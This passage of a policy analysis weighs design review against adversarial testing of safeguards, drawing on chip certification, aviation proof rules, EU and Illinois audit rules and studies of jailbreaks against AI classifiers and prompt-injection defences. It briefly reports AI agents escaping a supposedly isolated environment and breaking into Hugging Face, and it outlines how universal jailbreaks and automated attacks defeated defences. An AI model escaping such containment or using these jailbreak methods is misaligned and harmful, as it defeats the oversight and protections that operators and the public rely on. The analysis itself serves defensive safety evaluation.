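Outsiders' choice of targets can also make reviewed systems look safer. Roche chose the YubiKey partly because it was the most widespread token of its kind, and he could study its chip because a cheap programmable card contained a similar one. He explains that small companies have difficulty attacking government products such as passports, even for a demonstration. A passport chip with no published break may be very secure, or outsiders may never have had a proper chance to attack it.

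EUCLEAK nearly went undiscovered. After the attack failed in 2023, Roche considered the project closed for good, but he resumed it in early 2024. If he hadn't, there would have been no paper, and the library's record would still have looked clean despite the flaw.

California's review suffers less from this problem because Bowen chose the systems before anyone knew what the red teams would find. The teams broke all three. But the three came from a few manufacturers in one period and were not a random sample of certified voting systems, so the result is weak evidence about other products. Even with a random sample, one could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that similar teams would break at least 37 per cent of such systems. Measuring how often reviewed systems withstand attack would require choosing many of them in advance, giving attackers the same time and access to each, and publishing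 failed attacks as well as successful ones.

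## AI safeguards under independent attack

Researchers have spent about a decade breaking published defences for machine-learning systems. The early work concerned adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner adapted known attacks to defeat defences that leading conferences had accepted, and Florian Tramèr and colleagues did the same in 2020. Conference reviewers normally read a paper's argument and test results without attacking the system themselves. If the designers tried only weak attacks, the reviewers see that few attacks succeeded and have little reason to doubt the result. Certified robustness avoids this problem, but only for small changes to an input.

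Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same weakness in defences for language models. They attacked twelve defences, some against prompt injections and others against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden answers. Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. MetaSecAlign's designers, for example, reported that 2 per cent of a standard set of attacks succeeded. Such tests typically used fixed lists of attacks, or general-purpose attack programs not adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead chose an attack method for each defence and adapted it.

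| Type of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Above 95% against all three |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detector | 4 | Above 90% against three, 71% against the fourth |
| Check that relies on a secret | 2 | Every case against one; 76% against the other, or 95% with full knowledge of its design |

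The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of scenarios, the competitors collectively succeeded in every one, while an automated search succeeded in 69 per cent. Because hundreds of people shared the work, this does not show that a person is more effective per hour than a program. But a developer who had run only the search would have wrongly concluded that the defence held in nearly a third of those scenarios.

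Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They allowed themselves a great deal of computing, and some of their attacks used a detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. They accept that detectors can still stop unsophisticated attackers. The twelve defences were not a random sample. If they had been, breaking all twelve would show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 78 per cent of such defences are breakable.

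An informed reviewer could have predicted some of these failures just by reading the papers. Researchers working on images had already learned that training on a fixed set of attacks gives little protection against new ones, and three of the twelve defences relied on such training. Approving a defence is harder than rejecting one, because the reviewer has to rule out attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

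Reading the design also helped the attackers. MELON, the defence with two figures in the table, runs a model twice and compares what it does. Full knowledge of this design raised the attackers' success rate from 76% to 95%. This result covers only one defence, but it is a rare measurement of how much design review can add to an attack.

### Constitutional Classifiers in successive tests

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have an unusually full public record. They screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model writes their training examples from a list of rules about what is allowed or forbidden.

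Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first large test, a private bounty programme. Anthropic invited 405 outsiders, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single reusable method that defeats a model's safeguards across most harmful requests in a domain. The participants knew the system's architecture and had to get detailed answers to ten questions. None of their 113 reports described a method that did so. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at about 4,720 hours (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

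However, this prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, so no company could have sold it. Anthropic then developed a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes this version as about as robust as the prototype.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, so a five-day test would have missed the four participants who did so in the last two. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

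Anthropic points out that the public test was easier for attackers than real life because an automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. If attackers find a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, there is a 28 per cent chance that they will find none in a test of 4,720 hours. The difference between the public and private results is therefore weak evidence that the prototype was stronger than the publicly tested version.

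Some accounts of the public test are wrong. *Operationalizing Gartner TRiSM*, a marketing page by Sherrets and Bozdemir for the bounty company HackerOne, quotes a claim that the test produced "zero universal jailbreaks". Anthropic's page records one, as does HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report further bounty testing of the old design and three new ones. They count a vulnerability as high-risk when a single attack gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

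| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate checks on requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, stronger second check | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

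The third row shows how much a clean result depends on who is attacking. Experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that version, though with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty found none for the fourth version in 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls it the most robust approach the company has tested. That may be true, but the evidence is thin. Even if the fourth version were no better than the first, there would be about a one in three chance of that result. Anthropic also changed the questions and payments between versions, chose and paid the bounty hunters, and published the results itself.

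The main weakness of the earlier design was that the classifier checking the answers could not see the questions. Sharma and colleagues had seen the danger and trained the other classifier to block requests that tried to exploit it. A design reviewer would probably have found the same weakness and might have accepted the same remedy. Only further attacks showed that the remedy was inadequate.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, later broke Constitutional Classifiers with a fully automated attack. Its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that finding a universal jailbreak took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330. Anthropic confirmed that this result would have met the standard for its bounty. The same method also defeated the classifier that screened requests to OpenAI's GPT-5, at a cost of about $210.

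The low price is slightly misleading. The Institute spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the Institute's help. As with SIKE, the attack took a long time to discover but few resources to run. The Institute also used accounts that were exempt from bans. An ordinary user who triggered the classifier so often would probably have lost access. Both companies have since added countermeasures.

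### How long experts take

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. The expert effort this took rose about fortyfold between two models released six months apart, from 10 minutes to 7 hours according to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of the Institute (Davies, 2025).

These figures do not describe models in general. On one model, the testers needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but only about 10 minutes to get other harmful material. Davies also reports that a model's general capability was a poor guide to its resistance to attack. Capability would account for only about a tenth of the variation (squared correlation 0.097). He attributes the improvement to developers' effort and investment.

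The times may not have kept rising. The Decoder reports that in 2026 the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. The Institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety documentation. Cyber and biological safeguards may differ too much for these times to form a trend.

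Expert hours per jailbreak also give a rough value for *r*, the rate at which testers break a weak safeguard, which is needed to calculate the exchange rate between review and testing. If a weak safeguard lasts 7 hours on average, a design review that multiplies the odds of soundness by nine provides as much evidence as 7 × ln 9, or about 15, hours of unsuccessful attack by the same experts. If it lasts 10 minutes, the review provides as much evidence as 22 minutes of attack. Skipping such an attack therefore saves developers very little expert time. The estimate is crude because each time comes from a single success, and a few weak safeguards might last far longer than the average. Testers as good as the Institute's are also scarce, so finding them may take longer than the attack.

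### Four models under the same attacks

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran the same set of attacks on four leading models and published its failures as well as its successes. It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

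| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The two clean results are informative because the same attacks broke the other two models. The rule of three also applies to the random attacks, since FAR.AI did not choose them to suit the model. With no successes in 1,000, the rule implies that at most about 0.3 per cent of similar random attacks would produce a universal jailbreak.

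The $14,200 figure is less certain. It appears to be the cost of the unsuccessful search, and a search can fail through bad luck. If each dollar has the same small chance of success, spending $14,200 without a success shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the average cost of a success is above about $4,700. That is still 17 times the figure for Gemini and about 80 times the figure for Grok.

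FAR.AI presents its standard as a minimum and says that passing it does not certify a model as secure. It left out the more complex and expensive attacks and did not measure how useful the answers would be to a criminal. The Institute's results for GPT-5.6 support this caution. OpenAI reportedly blocked the specific methods the Institute had found before launch, so better defences may explain part of the difference between the Institute's results and FAR.AI's. The Institute's greater skill and access could explain the rest.

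FAR.AI had also helped to test earlier versions of Anthropic's classifiers, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, so Anthropic may already have blocked some of the methods FAR.AI favours. Fable 5 would then be stronger against those methods, but the clean result would be weaker evidence of its resistance to unfamiliar ones.

A reader of published design descriptions might have picked the two stronger models. Anthropic had described its classifiers in detail, and Cunningham and colleagues summarise a published OpenAI design in which a fast check passes suspicious conversations to a stronger check. FAR.AI credits the stronger models' results to several independent layers of protection. But a random pick of two models from the four would be right one time in six. Without a forecast written down beforehand, hindsight also makes the answer look more obvious than it was.

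Other documents would have misled a reader. Google DeepMind had published a careful account of how a developer should stress-test its safeguards, yet FAR.AI broke Gemini's for $278. The account described a general process rather than the protection on that particular model, which is a common limitation of public documents. Counting layers of safeguards is also unreliable, because Nasr and colleagues still got through when they combined several detectors. A reader could not have learned from the published descriptions that the gap was fiftyfold or more.

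Reviewers with confidential access might do better. To find out, an evaluator could ask them to rank several models and estimate the effort needed to break each, then seal their answers until the attackers have finished. Even four models would give a first indication, but measuring the reviewers' accuracy would take many more.

### Failures around the model

Some safeguards fail because of the ordinary software around them. During Anthropic's private bounty, one report looked like a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let users see a little more text after the classifier had flagged an answer. The design was right but the code did not follow it, so a careful reader could have found the error in the code but not in the design documents.

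In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. In a pilot that began that month, the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research had access to OpenAI's code, documents and staff and found previously unknown weaknesses in its monitoring of agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

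The pilot is encouraging for design review, because two researchers found these weaknesses in about three weeks. But the evaluators published only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, so outsiders cannot tell how much of what they found came from reading the code and how much from testing. Reading and testing are hard to separate in any case. OpenAI has also given the UK Institute its internal policies, prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed, and the Institute's team used what it learned about the design to create attacks.

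### How AI safeguards differ from certified chips

Some lessons from certified chips do not apply to AI safeguards, because the two differ in ways that change how useful review and testing are.

An evaluator can compare a chip's signing function with a published standard, but the weapons classifier has no such standard, which favours testing. Testers still need expert reviewers to choose the questions and decide what counts as a harmful answer. In Anthropic's private bounty, participants succeeded on the hardest question in 4 reports and on the easiest in more than 30, so a different choice of questions could have changed the result. Sharma and colleagues also found that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the grading, for example with very long answers, rather than beating the classifiers.

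AI safeguards also change much more often. Infineon's flawed library stayed in use for about 14 years, so one good attack on it would have been informative for a long time. Anthropic tested four classifier designs in roughly a year. Each repeat of the 1,736 hours of human attacks would take one person most of a year of full-time work. Frequent updates favour review for the code that routes messages, because a reader can often see that a small change does not affect security. Reading a classifier's learned weights does not show what a change to them will do, so the developer needs automated attacks it can repeat often, and human attackers after larger changes.

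Attacking an AI safeguard also costs far less than copying a YubiKey, which took physical access and expensive equipment. The UK Institute's 660,000 queries cost about a twentieth of a cent each. At that price, an attacker can find a weakness that appears once in 100,000 attempts, which reviewers cannot rule out by reading the design. This favours testing, which the low price also makes cheaper. But reviewers can usefully ask whether the company notices when somebody fails thousands of times. The Institute likewise recommended monitoring patterns across many requests, since a classifier that judges each request separately will miss them.

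Chip attackers also improve over time, as TPM-Fail and EUCLEAK showed. Attackers of AI safeguards may improve faster, because they can use AI models and share a successful prompt with anyone. A clean test result therefore goes out of date even if the safeguard stays the same. This favours restrictions that work regardless of the attacker's skill, such as CaMeL's limits on what an agent may do, which reviewers are well suited to check. It also favours retesting classifiers and refusal training regularly.

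Fast patching is the best argument for postponing some attacks until after release. Most chips with Infineon's flaw will keep it until their owners throw them away, but a company can replace a classifier on its own servers within weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives an example. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. By June 12, the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's cyber safeguards, and it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases.

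The new classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often, and how much danger it removed is disputed. Anthropic called the bypass minor and said that weaker models could do the same things, while the government had thought it serious enough to restrict the model. The weakness led to a suspension of more than two weeks, so developers have good reason to look for such problems before release.

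Fast patching also helps only if the patch works. A configuration problem prevented the Institute from confirming that OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5 stopped its jailbreak, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes OpenAI made after their pilot either. A reviewer can check that a company has installed a new classifier, but somebody has to repeat the attack, with variations, to find out whether the classifier makes a difference. Open-weight models do not benefit from fast patching. According to Davies, they were also about 15 times easier to break than closed models.

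## When rules accept analysis in place of testing

Aviation regulators have written down when a proof can replace a test. Airliner software has to meet DO-178, a standard that the industry and its regulators developed together. Until 2011, a developer who wanted to rely on proof had to get it approved as an "alternative method". *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a set of conference slides, reports that persuading the authorities to accept this for the Airbus A380 was not easy. The next version of the standard, DO-178C, has a supplement, DO-333, that states what a proof must achieve before a developer can omit certain tests.

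### Proofs in place of unit tests

A unit test checks one small part of a program against a detailed requirement. Suppose a function turns a pilot's command, a number *c* from −100 to 100, into a rudder angle that must stay between −25 and 25 degrees. A tester would run the function on a few values of *c* and check the angles, while a proof would cover every value of *c*.

*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes how Airbus uses analysis in place of testing. An engineer writes a function's requirement as a contract, which states what the function may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Once the code is written, a tool tries to prove that the code fulfils the contract.

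Testers also have to measure which parts of the code their tests ran, because code that never ran may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or a feature nobody asked for. A proof does not run the code, so DO-333 replaces this measurement with four checks:

- The developer has proved every requirement, and has identified and justified every assumption behind the proofs.
- The requirements specify what should happen for every possible input.
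- The code makes no output depend on an input that the design does not connect to it.
- The program contains no code without a requirement behind it. The developer has to check this by review or by some analysis other than formal proof.

In the rudder example, the first check is to show that *c* cannot leave the range from −100 to 100. The developer must also show that the proved property holds for the compiled program the aircraft runs, so Airbus examines what the compiler produces from the proven code.

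Airbus still needs many tests. It writes its higher-level requirements informally, so it has to test whether the parts work together, including their timing and their behaviour on the hardware. DO-333 therefore lets proof replace one kind of test, which narrows the overall testing programme.

Airbus has used the method for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. It found that proof took less work overall than unit testing, mainly because it made maintenance easier. Moy and Ledinot give no figure for this saving. They report that at Dassault-Aviation, another manufacturer, proofs took about a person-month to set up and then saved about a person-month with each software release. But Dassault's proofs replaced manual analysis, not tests, so the figure is a poor basis for estimating what replacing tests would save. Several of the article's contributors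 worked for the two manufacturers or for companies that specialise in software verification. Their evidence covers cost and regulators' acceptance, but they do not compare the errors that proofs and unit tests missed.

DO-333 addresses faults rather than attacks. The standard also requires developers to check robustness, but this means that software keeps working despite abnormal inputs and conditions, such as a broken sensor. An attacker, by contrast, may search for a value that the engineers forgot. This makes no difference inside the proven range, because the proof covers every input there. But the proof offers no protection if an attacker can violate its assumptions, for example by feeding the function a command of 5,000. An AI developer who borrowed DO-333's rules would have to justify each assumption against somebody trying to break it.

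Moy and Ledinot also observe that errors in systems already in use tend to come from the requirements more than from the code. KRACK and the geofence failure in HACMS both came from the requirements. A rule that accepts proofs still relies on the people who write and review the requirements to catch such errors.

### The European code's exemptions

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies skip outside evaluation if a model closely resembles an earlier one. Companies can voluntarily use the code, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models. The lead drafters assumed there would be only 5 to 15 such providers, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text.

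The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to evaluate a model themselves and, with two exceptions, to have qualified outsiders evaluate it too. They may omit the outside evaluation if "the model is a similarly safe or safer model pursuant to Appendix 2.2", or if they "fail to appoint adequately qualified independent external evaluators, despite using early search efforts", such as a public call open for 20 business days.

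For the first exception, the company compares the new model with a "safe reference model", separately for each kind of large-scale risk. Three things have to be true:

- The company does not reasonably foresee any "materially different systemic risk scenario" for the new model.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
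- The company knows of no difference between the models, including in their safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

There is a good case for this exception because evaluators are scarce, and repeating a full evaluation on a nearly identical model would leave them less time for new models. A new flagship model will usually outscore its predecessor, so it usually will not qualify for the exception.

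The reasoning is sound when the reference model was safe because it lacked a dangerous ability. If that model could not help anyone build a weapon, a new model with the same scores probably cannot either. But if the reference model was safe because a classifier blocked dangerous requests, the benchmarks do not show whether the new model's classifier works. Davies found that a model's capability is a poor predictor of how well it resists attack. The exemption then depends on the company knowing of no relevant difference between the models, and a company that has not attacked the new model thoroughly will know of fewer differences.

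The code also lets a company use as a reference any model that was on the market before the code appeared, as long as the company knows enough about the model and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A model can qualify even if nobody outside the company has ever attacked it, in which case the exemption treats a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Older models may well be safe because they are less capable, but that should be the stated reason for accepting them.

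An exempt model might also become the reference for the next one. The code requires a newer reference model to have completed the full risk assessment, and it describes exempted evaluations as parts still to be completed if the model later loses its exemption. On a strict reading, an exempt model therefore does not qualify as a reference. The European AI Office, which assesses compliance, should hold companies to that reading. Otherwise, changes that are each too small to require outside evaluation could add up to a model very different from the last one outsiders evaluated.

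The list of what counts as a difference varies between two copies of the code in circulation. The copy by Samwald and colleagues includes architecture and "affordances" (such as the tools a model can use). The Future of Life Institute's copy omits both but keeps the catch-all about other reasonable grounds. The omission is important for an agent that has just gained access to a company's email.

The second exception prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking a release. That aim is reasonable, but it is unrelated to whether the model is safe. The company must "take into account the potential additional uncertainty" when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it makes that decision itself, and the exception sets no deadline for an outside evaluation. A better rule would require the company to release the model to fewer users until that evaluation was done.

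Under either exception, companies must still evaluate their safeguards "under adversarial pressure", including jailbreaks, and do so more thoroughly the more their safety decision depends on those safeguards. The exceptions allow the company's own staff to carry out the attacks instead of independent testers. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss, but also had outsiders review the work.

### What American audits examine

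Illinois was the first US state to require audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and the first audits are due from January 2028. The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each company to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, and to comply with it. Among other things, the framework has to describe the company's approach to using third parties to assess how well its safeguards work. Once a year, an auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with this part of the law and examines its internal controls.

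The law does not require anyone to attack the safeguards. An audit can show that a company broke a promise in its own framework, but it can do little about a promise that is too weak. If a framework promises six weeks of outside attack before each release and the company allows only two weeks, the auditor should report it. But a company whose framework promises only that an outside expert will read the safeguard's documentation could pass its audit without any outsider having tried to get past the classifier.

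Lawyers read the requirement slightly differently. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the law's framework provisions. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists verifying how effective safeguards actually are among the things that distinguish AI audits from more familiar ones. An ambitious auditor might verify this, but the statute does not include it in the required contents of the report.

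The Illinois rules are stronger on access and independence. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law, and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit, though the company may require the auditor to read it on site without taking notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The company still chooses and pays its auditor, as Common Criteria vendors do, and no government body has to approve the auditor's report. The company sends the state a redacted copy, and DLA Piper finds no provision that explicitly gives state officials a right to the full report.

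California's two laws of 2026 are mainly about who may assess AI systems and by what standards. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how verification organisations can assess whether systems comply with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a register of auditors with standards for their independence. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes SB 813 more broadly, as covering safety, risk and safeguards. These descriptions could both be right, because a California State Assembly committee's account of the bill says a new commission would write minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards based on the best current practice. If the final law kept that structure, the commission will decide whether an assessment must include an attack.

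The six companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, so they could keep the pledge by hiring someone only to audit their paperwork. Congress may go further. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill that would have the government license the organisations that audit large developers.

These audits may still do a lot of good. An auditor with full access could discover that a company skipped its own red-team exercise or ignored the results, which outside testers could not know. But a regulator should not accept a clean compliance audit as a reason to shorten adversarial testing, because the auditor may never have examined whether the safeguard works.

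### Levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, take less on trust, and cover risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

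The access rules in Illinois partly meet AAL-2. But the Illinois audit is narrower, because the auditor mainly compares the company's conduct with the law and the company's own framework. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of confirming that the company met the ones it picked.

Their scale ranks audits by how little the auditor must take on trust, whereas the Common Criteria scale for vulnerability analysis ranks products by how strong an attacker they must withstand. A regulator needs both kinds of information. Even if a well-informed auditor confirmed beyond doubt that a company's red team attacked a classifier for a week and found nothing, the red team could still have been poor.

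The proposal is most useful on how long a finding stays valid. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. A review of the weapons classifier might, for example, lapse when the company changes the refusal threshold or gives the model a new tool. This would deal with the drift that Patel described in certified products. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI, so they have an interest in more auditing, but findings that expire make an audit less valuable to a company that wants to advertise it.

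### Seven conditions

These rules and the record of certified and proven systems point to much the same conditions for letting review take the place of attack:

- **A precise property.** DO-333 requires one for every proof. Without it, a reviewer has nothing definite to check the safeguard against.
- **A complete threat model.** The reviewer has to know who might attack and by what routes, and the assumptions have to hold against people who want to break them.
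- **The same system in use.** Airbus checks its compiled code for this reason. In Anthropic's private bounty, a programming error let text through that the design would have blocked.
- **Full access and no stake.** Illinois requires much of this for auditors, apart from letting the company choose and pay them.
- **Measured accuracy.** Somebody should know how often earlier reviews approved safeguards that attackers later broke.
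- **Limited and reversible harm.** If the review is wrong, the company has to find out and fix the problem before it leads to serious damage.
- **A date for later testing.** The German and Dutch certification schemes set one for heavily reused chips, and Brundage and colleagues would add events that trigger a new review.

None of the rules described here makes an exemption depend on measured accuracy. The EU could start measuring it cheaply by having the AI Office randomly select some of the models that companies claim are similar to a safe one and ask outsiders to evaluate them anyway. If 29 such evaluations found no serious problem, the Office could say with 95 per cent confidence that evaluators of that quality would find such a problem in fewer than about 10 per cent of exempt models. Completing 29 evaluations might take years because the code covers so few companies, but even a handful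 would discourage careless claims.

A developer who wants to replace adversarial testing altogether needs to meet all of these conditions except the date, though setting a date is still wise because attackers improve. A developer who narrows the testing needs to meet them only for the part that testers will skip. Shortening the testing requires evidence that reviewers would catch the flaws that attackers would find late. Postponing it doesn't require a precise property, but it does require that any harm be limited and reversible and that the testing have a fixed date.

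### Four safeguards judged by the conditions

The company and its regulator are responsible for full access, independent reviewers and a date for later testing, whatever the safeguard. The other conditions depend more on what the reviewer is examining.

| Condition | Small isolation component | Misuse classifier | Refusal training | Minor update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise property | Yes, in its specification | Only for the routing code | No | Only if the change is readable |
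| Complete threat model | Nearly, if it assumes a hostile agent | No, wording is open-ended | No, wording is open-ended | Earlier one, plus newer attacks |
| Same system in use | Easy to check | Until the next retraining | Until the next retraining | Yes, once installed |
| Measured accuracy of review | Some, from proven systems | No | No | No, but easy to collect |
| Limited, reversible harm | Not if a dangerous agent escapes | Depends on the misuse | Depends on the misuse | Often, if the old version still works |
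| Substitution that survives | Narrowing | Narrowing; sometimes postponement | Postponement for mild harms | Shortening |

Suppose a small isolation component, a program of 2,000 lines, controls which internet addresses an AI agent can contact. Its specification allows messages only to addresses on a list. If a proof shows that the compiled program obeys this rule even when the agent controls everything else inside the sandbox, the proof can replace adversarial testing of that one property, much as proof replaces unit tests at Airbus.

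Testers should spend the time on everything around the property, which might include a website that forwards messages elsewhere, a program that starts with the wrong settings, or hardware that leaks information. If experts have only read the component, with no proof, the case for leaving it untested is weaker, and a short attack on it would be a sensible check. Finifter overlooked flaws in the websites he reviewed even when he had found similar ones nearby.

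For the weapons classifier, reviewers can approve the code that routes messages, so testing can be narrowed to leave that code out. The classifier's judgement of what is harmful still needs testing because it has no precise specification to review it against. Shortening the test is also hard to defend. In Anthropic's seven-day public test, all the successful participants got through in the last two days, and the company could not have predicted that from a design document.

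Postponing some attack tests can be reasonable for a classifier that filters routine spam and runs on the company's own servers. It is not reasonable for a weapons classifier if a few answers could cause serious damage. Nor is it reasonable for any classifier shipped with an open-weight model, because users can remove the classifier.

Reviewers can do least with refusal training, because the safeguard is part of the model's learned weights and has no separate code to read. They may find reasons to reject it, but they seldom find enough to approve it. For mild harms, such as offensive jokes, a company could release the model and test it afterwards. For serious harms, none of the four kinds of substitution is justified while the company relies on refusals.

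A company does not need to have its model's refusals attacked separately if its safety case assumes that refusal training fails completely and still shows an acceptable risk. This fits the European code's rule that testing should be deeper where the safety decision depends more on a particular safeguard. The attackers then have to test the other safeguards on a version of the model that does not refuse, which is a harder test of those safeguards.

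The case for shortening adversarial testing is strongest for a minor update to a safeguard that has already been attacked at length. The reviewer asks only whether the change could have created a new weakness, as in maintenance updates under Common Criteria. The company can rerun all the earlier attacks automatically, then add a short new attack aimed at the change.

A rough calculation shows how short a new test could be after a small change. Suppose a company is 95 per cent confident in a safeguard after a long attack has failed to break it. The company then makes a small change to the routing code, and reviewers put the chance of a new weakness at 2 per cent. Confidence falls to 93.1 per cent. If testers would take seven hours on average to break a weak version, about two and a half hours of unsuccessful attack would restore confidence to 95 per cent.

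If the company has retrained the classifier instead, reviewers cannot interpret the change in its weights. They might put the chance of a new weakness at 30 per cent, which would lower confidence to 66.5 per cent, and restoring it would take about 16 hours. These figures are invented and assume that any new weakness would be about as easy to find as the old ones, but they illustrate why calling an update "minor" should depend on what reviewers can rule out, not on how little work it took.

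Small risks also add up. If each of 20 updates has an independent 2 per cent chance of creating a weakness, there is a 33 per cent chance that at least one does. The company should therefore schedule a full attack after a fixed number of updates, even if reviewers were right to call each update minor.
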